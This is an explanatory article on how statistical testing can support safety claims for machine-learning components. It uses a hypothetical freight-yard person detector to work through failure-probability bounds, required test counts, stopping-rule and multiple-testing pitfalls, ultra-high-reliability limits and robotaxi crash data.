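# Statistical confidence as safety evidence for machine learning components

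## Why deterministic tests do not settle the safety of a learned component

Much of safety engineering consists of showing, before a machine enters service, that the remaining risk of it harming people is acceptable. For software, a large part of the evidence comes from tests, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare each result with the one the requirements call for. This method is poorly suited to a machine learning (ML) component, which is the part of a larger system that contains a trained model, often a neural network, and the processing of its inputs and outputs. A training procedure derives the component's behaviour from examples, and the results are usually but not always correct.

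In a hypothetical freight yard, a driverless vehicle moves trailers around an area where people also walk. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for people, and the vehicle must stop when a person is in its path. Each encounter with a person is one *demand*, an occasion on which the component must act correctly. The network fails on that demand if it does not report the person early enough for the vehicle to stop. Missing the person in a single image does no harm if the network detects them in the next image, a fraction of a second later. The yard's owner will accept at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands.

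At 20 encounters a day, a vehicle that only just met that target would miss a person about once every 500 days, and a fleet of fifty would do so about every ten days. The target makes sense only if the yard has other protection, such as a low speed limit and a bumper that cuts power to the drive on contact.

### From hazard to test

The conventional process starts from harm and works down to code. In a hazard analysis, engineers go through each function of a machine and ask what happens if it stops working or acts when it should not. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has an unusually explicit version for large airplanes. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits the probability of a "major" failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins, to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and that of a "catastrophic" one, with multiple deaths, to about 10⁻⁹. The agency has assigned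 probabilities to these terms since 1982 to supplement engineering judgement.

The hazard also determines an *integrity level*, a grade of required rigour. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). Carmakers use ASIL A to D, which they derive from the severity of the injury, the time spent exposed to the hazard and the driver's chance of averting it. Aviation has design assurance levels (DAL), with A the strictest. Only the SIL scheme comes with failure targets of its own, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce:

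| Level | Failures per demand, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

At one encounter an hour, the yard detector's miss rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times too many even for SIL 1. In the middle column, 1 in 10,000 lies on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but that column is for functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and the vehicle meets people every day. It would therefore be a mistake to advertise the detector as being on that boundary.

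Engineers start from the safety requirement ("stop when a person is in the path") and derive requirements for each subsystem and then for each software module, and programmers write code to meet them. Records link every requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check it, and link every line back to a requirement so that no code is there without a reason. This process is called the V-model because engineers draw it as a V, with refinement down the left arm and testing up the right. Each test has a definite expected result. For example, if the limit is 2 m and the distance sensor reads 1.9 m, the brake signal must be on.

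Engineers use structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that the tests exercise, to judge whether they have tested enough. In airborne software, the tests for a level C program must execute every statement, and those for level B must also take every branch. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, every condition that feeds into a decision must independently affect the outcome in some test (*Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). For the rule "brake if a person is in the path and the vehicle is moving", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition being false while the other is true.

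Coverage works because a branch treats every input in a group the same way. When a programmer writes "if the distance is below 2 m, brake", the code divides all possible distances into two groups, so a passed test at 1.2 m is good evidence about untested distances such as 1.3 m and 0.7 m.

### Random failures and design faults

Safety engineers have long worked with probabilities, mostly for hardware. Nobody can tell when a particular relay will stick, but the rate across thousands of relays is steady, so a designer can look it up and use it in a calculation. IEC 61508 calls this a *random hardware failure*. The mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems* quotes the standard's note that engineers can predict the rates of such failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rates of *systematic* failures. Morgan (2018), in the same thread, quotes a definition of a systematic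 failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, includes "some particular combination of inputs" among the typical triggers.

Software failures are systematic. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took this to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A failure rate is an odd way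 to describe this error, because it was in the program from the start and fixing it would have removed it permanently.

So the industry addressed software faults through the development process. The FAA reasons that exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems, and that applicants may instead use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, expressly assigns no failure rate to software developed to a given level. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, likewise present the numerical safety integrity level (SIL) targets as measures for random hardware failures.

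Some reliability researchers, including Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, never accepted this division. They argue that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances recur exactly, but nobody knows when such an input will arrive, so failures in operation still form a random process. Daniels and Tudor, who defend the division, quote this argument and answer it with counterexamples. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, and a leap-day fault can stay hidden through almost four years of correct operation.

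Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the second case a textbook sampling mistake, because the tests have to sample dates if behaviour depends on the date. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the counterexamples violate the conditions for using the statistical model at all. The critics are right. Programs with hidden state show that somebody must check the model's assumptions, but the model can still be used where those assumptions hold. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection software, which had a hard-wired second system behind it, was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Both sides agree that no such test can establish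 a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in advance.

For ordinary software, engineers did not have to take a side in the dispute, because they could seek approval by following a rigorous process instead. Much of that approach is unavailable for neural networks.

### What a neural network breaks

When engineers apply the same steps to the yard detector, the vehicle-level requirement stays the same, but the next level down needs a rule for recognising a person in an image, and nobody can write one. People crouch behind wheels, carry sheets of plywood and wear hoods. The developers collected labelled images because they had no such rule. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from the "shall" statements in which engineers write requirements. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty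 in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, describes a "specification paradox": if engineers use learning because they cannot specify the behaviour, how do they define the conditions under which it is safe?

Engineers can still write a performance requirement. In Burton's example, the function must detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, at a rate and with a positional accuracy sufficient to avoid collisions. This sets how often the function must succeed, but it gives no rule that a programmer could use to work out how to treat a particular image.

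Tracing code to requirements also fails for a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed *activation function*. A camera-based detector may have millions of weights, and training adjusts them together to reduce the total error on the example images. A reviewer can name the requirement behind a line of ordinary code, but no individual weight has its own requirement. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) proposed tracing neurons to recognisable features instead, and found that existing techniques achieved this only in part.

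Code coverage is also weak evidence that a neural network is safe. The code that runs the network is a few short loops that multiply, add and apply the activation function. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore give 100% coverage. A single photograph of an empty yard can be enough, even if the network's weights are random.

Cheng and colleagues show that the number of tests MC/DC requires depends on the activation function. Smooth functions such as the arctangent contain no branch, so one test satisfies the criterion. The common ReLU function outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum through, which amounts to an if-then-else in every neuron. Each additional neuron doubles the number of possible branch combinations, so 300 neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ of them. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) also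 concludes that full MC/DC is either trivial or intractable.

Researchers have designed coverage measures for neural networks to replace those used for conventional code. *Neuron coverage*, as defined in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), requires that at least one test activate each hidden neuron. *Sign-Sign Coverage* adapts MC/DC by requiring tests in which a change of sign in one neuron, independently of its neighbours, changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) checked whether such measures track a test set's power to expose errors. For Sign-Sign Coverage, it used 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for an image classifier, and compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs, which are images with small deliberate changes meant to fool the network. The correlation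 was −0.54, so test sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. Five other structural measures also showed no moderate or strong positive correlation. Adversarial images are an unusual kind of problem, and dusk and rain are a greater threat to a yard detector, but nobody should use a measure with that record to decide when testing is complete.

Deterministic tests do not settle the safety of a learned component, probably because nobody assigns a meaning to its neurons, whereas a branch condition in ordinary code represents a situation the programmer had in mind. A component that passes a test on one image of a man in a yellow jacket may therefore fail on the next image of the same man.

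Mathematical proof over all inputs would avoid the sampling problem, and Cheng and colleagues tried it on networks that suggest lane changes on a highway. They translated each network into a set of constraints and computed the largest leftward speed it could suggest with another vehicle on the left. Among networks trained on the same data, the results ranged from 0.47 to 2.11, and not every network was guaranteed to meet the safety property. The computation took almost four hours for a network labelled 4 × 50 and timed out for the next size up, 4 × 60, although the team could still prove a looser limit of 3 m/s for the larger network. Those networks had 84 input variables, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels or more. Defining the inputs that a proof should cover may be a greater obstacle than size. "There is a vehicle on the left" was a condition on the highway networks'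 inputs, but nobody has a formula over pixels for "there is a person in this picture".

### The same image gives the same answer

The yard detector is normally deterministic. Once the developers have frozen the weights, the network is a fixed piece of arithmetic, and the same image usually produces the same output. An engineer who stores the images from a missed encounter can therefore normally reproduce the miss. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the common explanation that traditional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and well-defined expected results, and that machine learning systems violate both assumptions. The claim about determinism is false for the yard detector, but some systems do vary their output for the same input. Many language models choose words at random from a computed distribution, and some parallel processors add numbers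 in varying order, which changes the rounding.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable", which is closer to the truth. But they go a little too far when they add that the model will respond consistently to similar inputs, since Burton lists sensitivity to small input changes among the known weaknesses of trained models. Shaw, writing mainly about language models, cites Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic. For the detector, the probability must come from something other than the arithmetic.

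It comes from two places. One is the yard: nobody knows who will step out next, in what clothing and what light. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, variation in the world that no amount of testing removes. The other is ignorance about the network. Of all the encounters the yard could produce, it handles some and misses others, and the line between them is already fixed, but nobody has a map of it. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce. (ML researchers also use the pair for single predictions, where a blurred image is an aleatoric problem and an unfamiliar kind of object an epistemic one.)

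Both enter the *failure probability*, the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn from real operation:

p = Σ Q(x) · f(x)

Here x runs over the possible encounters, Q(x) is the chance that the next encounter is x, and f(x) is 1 if the detector misses it and 0 if not. Q is the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. The network's f is deterministic, but p is still a probability because it depends on which encounter comes next. It therefore also depends on where the detector is used. Suppose that the detector misses 1 in 1,000 encounters at dusk and none at other times. In a yard with 5% of its encounters at dusk, p is 1 in 20,000 and the detector meets its target. In a yard with 20% at dusk, the same network has a p of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the allowed rate.

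A miss is thus a systematic failure in the sense of IEC 61508, with a definite cause in the design. The usual remedy of correcting the fault is much less effective in a network than in conventional code, where a programmer can change a faulty line and leave the rest alone. Retraining a network to fix one miss may shift many weights at once and create a miss elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

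Claims about p bring in the word "confidence", which safety engineers, statisticians and ML developers use for different things.

- A *confidence level* belongs to a statistical procedure and is the frequency with which the procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use. Example: "The test results show, at a 95% confidence level, that the detector misses fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000."
- A *confidence score* is the number that a model attaches to its own output. Example: "The detector marked a person beside the trailer with a score of 0.87."
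- *Assurance confidence* is an assessor's degree of belief that a claim in the assurance case is true, the assurance case being the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Example: "The assessor is only fairly sure that the detector meets its target in this yard, because nobody took test images in snow."

These numbers are not interchangeable. Burton warns that a score does not necessarily indicate the probability of a correct output, so a detector that reports 0.87 may be right far less than 87% of the time. The 95% confidence level describes the statistical procedure and depends on its assumptions, including that the test encounters resemble the real ones. If the tests took place in a sunny yard in June, an assessor can have good reason to doubt the claim for January even if the calculation is correct.

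## Failure-probability claims and the number of tests they need

The yard's owner wants the developers to show that "the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, at a confidence level of 95%". This claim has a bound p, here 1 in 10,000, and a confidence level c, here 95%. If the detector's true failure probability were p or higher, the test procedure would produce the claim at most 5% of the time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, likewise say that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure.

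Claiming with 95% confidence that a detector meets its target means that a detector that falls short would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% chance of meeting its target, although even specialists write this. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the property holds. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, say that their own guarantee gives neither a probability for the model at hand nor an error rate among the models that pass. Suppose that a supplier submits 100 detectors, of which 95 miss people slightly too often and 5 never miss anyone. About 5 of the bad ones will pass by luck, along with the 5 good ones. About half of the approved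 detectors are then bad, even though the procedure worked as promised.

Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one misclassified image does not show a system to be defective, since a customer may accept one error in 10,000. It is more dangerous to assume that a system is safe because no test has failed. A hundred encounters without a miss only support an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate. Zhang and colleagues simulated a harmful model upgrade that had to pass on 32 separate groups of inputs. A rule that released the upgrade unless the data showed harm approved it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance approved it in 2.6%.

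### A test without failures

If the detector fails with probability p on each encounter, and the encounters are independent, it handles one encounter correctly with probability 1 − p and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the claim to hold at confidence level c, this chance of a lucky pass must be no more than 1 − c:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of encounters, rounded up:

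n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

A detector worse than p would pass even less often, so the developers only need to do the calculation at p. For the yard, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.9999) is −0.000100005, so they need 29,956 encounters without a miss. At 99% confidence they need 46,050. One vehicle with 20 encounters a day would take just over four years to collect 29,956 encounters, and a fleet of fifty would take a month.

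For small p, the formula gives about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%, the figures that Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear regulators and their technical advisers, gives the same order of magnitude, about 50,000 failure-free tests for 10⁻⁴ at 99%. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only 54% more encounters, while lowering the claimed failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 takes ten times as many. The regulators already want "extreme caution" for claims below 10⁻⁴.

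Looser targets need few tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills and must not let minors through. It uses 60 samples from under-18s to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%, and 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%.

### When the detector misses someone

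One miss in the 29,956 encounters is enough to defeat the claim, though the data still support a weaker one. The standard method for calculating it comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. If the detector failed k times in n encounters, the upper bound is the value of p that satisfies

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − c, summed over i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters are the failures. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. Any larger p would make that chance even smaller, so the procedure rules those values out. When k = 0, the left side reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the failure-free formula.

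One miss in 29,956 encounters gives a 95% bound of about 1 in 6,300. To support 1 in 10,000 despite one miss, the developers need about 47,400 encounters. A single failure therefore adds about 17,400 encounters, provided that the developers planned for it, for reasons explained below.

Planning for a miss or two makes the test longer but fairer to good detectors:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed at 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
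|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% | 39% |

The *power* of a test is the chance that a good system passes it. The shortest test has about a one in four chance of rejecting a detector that is ten times better than required. A detector only twice as good as required will probably fail all three tests, so the developers should aim for a failure probability far below the owner's limit before paying for a test.

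*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as by far the most widely used "exact" interval. "Exact" means that the true confidence never falls below the stated level, which is why some regulators insist on such intervals. They are wider than approximate intervals, but the extra width is worth accepting for rare failures, because the familiar approximation based on the bell curve gives an upper bound of zero whenever there are no failures, even after only ten encounters. Engineers should also check whether their software prints a one-sided or two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so using its upper end would lengthen the failure-free test from 29,956 encounters to 36,887.

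### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian assessor does attach a probability to the claim about this particular detector. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses how plausible each possible failure probability is before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n encounters without a miss, the plausibility of each value x is proportional to (1 − x)ⁿ, and the probability that the true value lies below p is

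1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

This reaches 95% at 29,955 encounters, one fewer than before. The numbers nearly agree because both methods use the same probability of a run with no misses, and the uniform prior acts as one extra success. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that this detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000, which is what people wrongly take the earlier result to mean.

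That probability depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, the assessor believes before the test that the detector has a 50% chance of missing more than half of all people and only a 1-in-10,000 chance of meeting its target. Nobody who had watched its development would believe that. One of the priors that Salako and Zhao examine has an average of 1 in 10,000 and puts the chance that the detector meets its target at 63% before any test. With that prior, 19,956 clean encounters are enough. The near-agreement therefore comes from the uniform prior, and an assessor who uses a more favourable one needs earlier evidence to justify it.

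### What has to be true of the test

All these numbers depend on each encounter being an independent draw from real operation, with the same chance of failure. Whether the test encounters resemble real ones is a separate and harder problem. Independence depends partly on what is counted as a test. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define a classifier's failure probability per random input and assume that successive inputs are independent. If the yard's engineers counted camera images as inputs, at ten images a second, they would have their 29,956 "tests" after about fifty minutes of video. But neighbouring images are nearly identical, which is a good reason to count encounters instead. Even encounters can be related, for example if the same worker in the same dark coat crosses the yard all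 evening.

Salako and Zhao model such clustering with the probability that one failure directly follows another. If this probability is one half, a detector exactly at the limit completes 29,956 encounters without a failure about 22% of the time instead of 5%, and the developers need roughly twice as many encounters to get back to 5%. In the extreme case, where the detector fails on either every encounter or none, it passes with probability 0.9999 however long the test lasts.

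Salako and Zhao also calculate the worst-case confidence of an assessor who allows for possible clustering. This confidence rises as clean results accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. The fall is surprising but reasonable, because a spotless record can also mean that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

The test needs a reliable way to tell when the detector has failed. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, including failures hidden by other faults. That is difficult in a yard, because a person the vehicle fails to detect will usually step aside and leave no trace in the log. If reviewers notice only 80% of misses, a detector exactly at the limit passes 9% of the time. A second sensor would help, as would reviewers who cannot see the detector's output, since people tend to accept a box already on the screen.

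The component must also stay the same throughout, including its weights, image processing and score threshold. If it tracks people from one image to the next, its memory must not carry over between encounters in a way that changes the odds of failure. Hidden influences can change those odds too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

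The bound still holds when a single threshold on a frozen network is set after the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set theirs this way, at the level where the software catches every minor in the sample, and they warn that this could make the result look too good. The final threshold misses more than 1 person in 10,000 only if none of the 29,956 test encounters came from the lowest-scoring 1 in 10,000, and the chance of that is again 5%. Setting the threshold this way can, however, cause more false alarms. In one of their simulations, an outlier among 600 samples pushed the threshold up to 26.9 years, and the software then flagged 29% of adults. The argument does not extend to retraining, which adjusts millions of numbers to fit the test instead of one.

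Finally, the acceptance limit and the stopping rule must be fixed before the test starts, because a developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can always find one that the detector meets. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before the measurement. They find that none of the major AI regulatory frameworks specifies an acceptable failure probability. Their own bound assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve after a suitable transformation, which the binomial calculation does not assume.

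### Stopping when the result looks good

Breaking the stopping rule can look like diligence. Suppose the developers plan for 29,956 encounters with no misses, but one miss occurs. They know that 47,400 encounters with one miss would also support the claim, so they keep testing, see no further misses and report 95% confidence. A detector exactly at the limit passes this two-step procedure 7.6% of the time, because it has two chances to pass. If the developers also allow a third step, with two misses in 63,000 encounters, it passes 9.4% of the time.

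The chance of error keeps growing with every further look. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that if an analyst repeats a standard 5% test as data arrive, the chance of a false rejection approaches 100% if the testing never ends. A *sequential test* accounts for repeated looks by setting a boundary that the running result has only a small, known chance of crossing by luck. The yard's developers may therefore look as often as they like if they choose a sequential test beforehand, but they may not turn an ordinary test into a sequential one after a miss.

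### Ten versions, one lucky pass

Training several models gives luck even more room. Suppose that the developers produce ten versions of the detector, each with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, so the claim "below 1 in 10,000" is false for all of them. Each version takes its own failure-free test on 29,956 new encounters and has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

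1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The developers then install the version that passed by chance, with a test report at 95% confidence. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, uncorrected testing led to the release of a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% with a corrected threshold.

The fix that needs the fewest test encounters is to choose a version before the formal test. The developers compare all ten versions on development data, freeze the best one and formally test only that one on fresh encounters. The chance of a false pass falls back to 5% because only one version takes the formal test, which still needs 29,956 encounters. Fresh data alone would not have been enough, since each of the ten versions above was also tested on fresh data.

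If the developers want ten attempts, they can divide the permitted 5% among them. Each version must then pass at 99.5% confidence, which takes 52,981 clean encounters. Zhang and colleagues also describe a method that avoids these extra encounters. The developers fix the order of the versions in advance, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first version that fails. A bad version can get through only if the first bad one in the order passes, and that has at most a 5% chance. However, a good version later in the order may never be tested.

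Collecting 52,981 new encounters for every version would be expensive, so developers will want to reuse the old ones. If they can see which people the detector missed, they will probably add those images to the training data, and the next version will pass because it was trained on them. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) shows that dividing the error allowance is not enough for a valid guarantee once each version depends on earlier test results. Before *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a reusable test set, the only known safe approach was to collect a new one each time.

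Reusing a test set safely depends on restricting what the developers learn from it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), whose team includes researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration, releases a single bit per test, approved or not. *TAME* (2026) relies on the same condition and replaces the test set after a fixed number of approvals. Until the yard's first approval, the developers learn only that each version failed, so they cannot adapt later versions to individual encounters. One set of 52,981 encounters can therefore serve all ten attempts, where ten separate sets would require 529,810.

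If testing continues after an approval, the next version may depend on the whole pattern of earlier passes and failures. Ten rounds can therefore produce 1,023 possible versions, and a simple correction for all of them requires about 99,300 failure-free encounters. Feng and colleagues reduce this number by passing an approved version's share of the error allowance on to later tests.

All of this works only while the engineers do not look at the encounters the detector missed, which are the ones they would most like to study. Once they look, those encounters become development data, and the next formal test needs new ones.

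## Very rare failures and the use of earlier evidence

Fifty yard vehicles can collect 29,956 encounters in a month, but the same approach is impractical for an aircraft's flight controls, where a catastrophic failure must occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. To support that rate at 95% confidence, a single test rig would have to run without failure for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years.

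### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹ per hour

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way other than testing to establish a very low failure rate before a system enters service, but neither pair found one.

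Littlewood and Strigini argue that requiring a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour is less extreme than it looks. They calculate that even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also argue that engineers who quantify the rest of the risk have no good reason to exempt the software.

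The next premise is that failure-free operation is weak evidence about the distant future. Suppose an assessor has no earlier knowledge and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of failing within the next 1,000, and even odds of running 10⁹ hours without failure would require 10⁹ earlier hours without failure. Butler and Finelli reach a similar result from the standard theory of life testing. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, and engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

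Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which, between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six experimental programs and found that the last fault that needed to be found would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. All this assumes that no repair introduces a new fault.

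Redundancy looks more promising, but separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If three teams each write a version of a program, the system goes with the majority, and each version independently fails once in a million executions, then two versions fail together only about 3 times in 10¹². In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are difficult for everyone, so two person detectors trained on similar photographs will probably both struggle with a man crouching behind a wheel.

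Feasible testing also cannot confirm that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour and fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

The remaining kinds of evidence are the developers' record and mathematical proof. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all these kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not several orders of magnitude stronger.

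The argument is convincing for systems that handle many inputs per second, but weaker where demands are rare and a simulator can produce them quickly. Butler and Finelli's own figures show that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they ever set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ for all software. They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and say that the main doubts are then about the simulator and how to recognise a failure.

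Both papers leave engineers with a difficult choice between keeping the required failure rate and approving the system on other grounds, as aviation does, or designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need such a low rate. British nuclear guidance took the second approach and never accepted a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. The yard's speed limit and contact bumper also reduce how reliable the software needs to be.

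### Road deaths and robotaxi mileage

The problem is milder for driverless cars, because the standard is the death rate of human drivers. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of a death. The failure-free formula gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles.

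Driverless Future, a website on autonomous vehicles, objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. That change raises the figure from 275 million miles to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The bell curve objection applies only to RAND's estimate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 5 billion miles to prove that it is better. Over that distance the fleet would still cause more than 40 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a tolerable approximation.

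Robotaxis have since covered distances of this order. Waymo, the largest American operator, compares its crashes over 220.6 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, with police-reported human crashes in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its totals of crashes avoided. They are given with exact 95% intervals for Waymo's count, treating the human rate as known.

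| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

The difference is too large for chance to explain, even with only three crashes. The last row would be consistent with no improvement only if the human benchmark were nearly six times too high. The results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none 29% of the time.

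The benchmark is a bigger source of doubt than the sample size. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It corrects for unreported human crashes only in the first row, which probably makes the other two comparisons less favorable to Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so the figures describe an improvement on existing traffic but do not show that the cars are safer than an attentive driver. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

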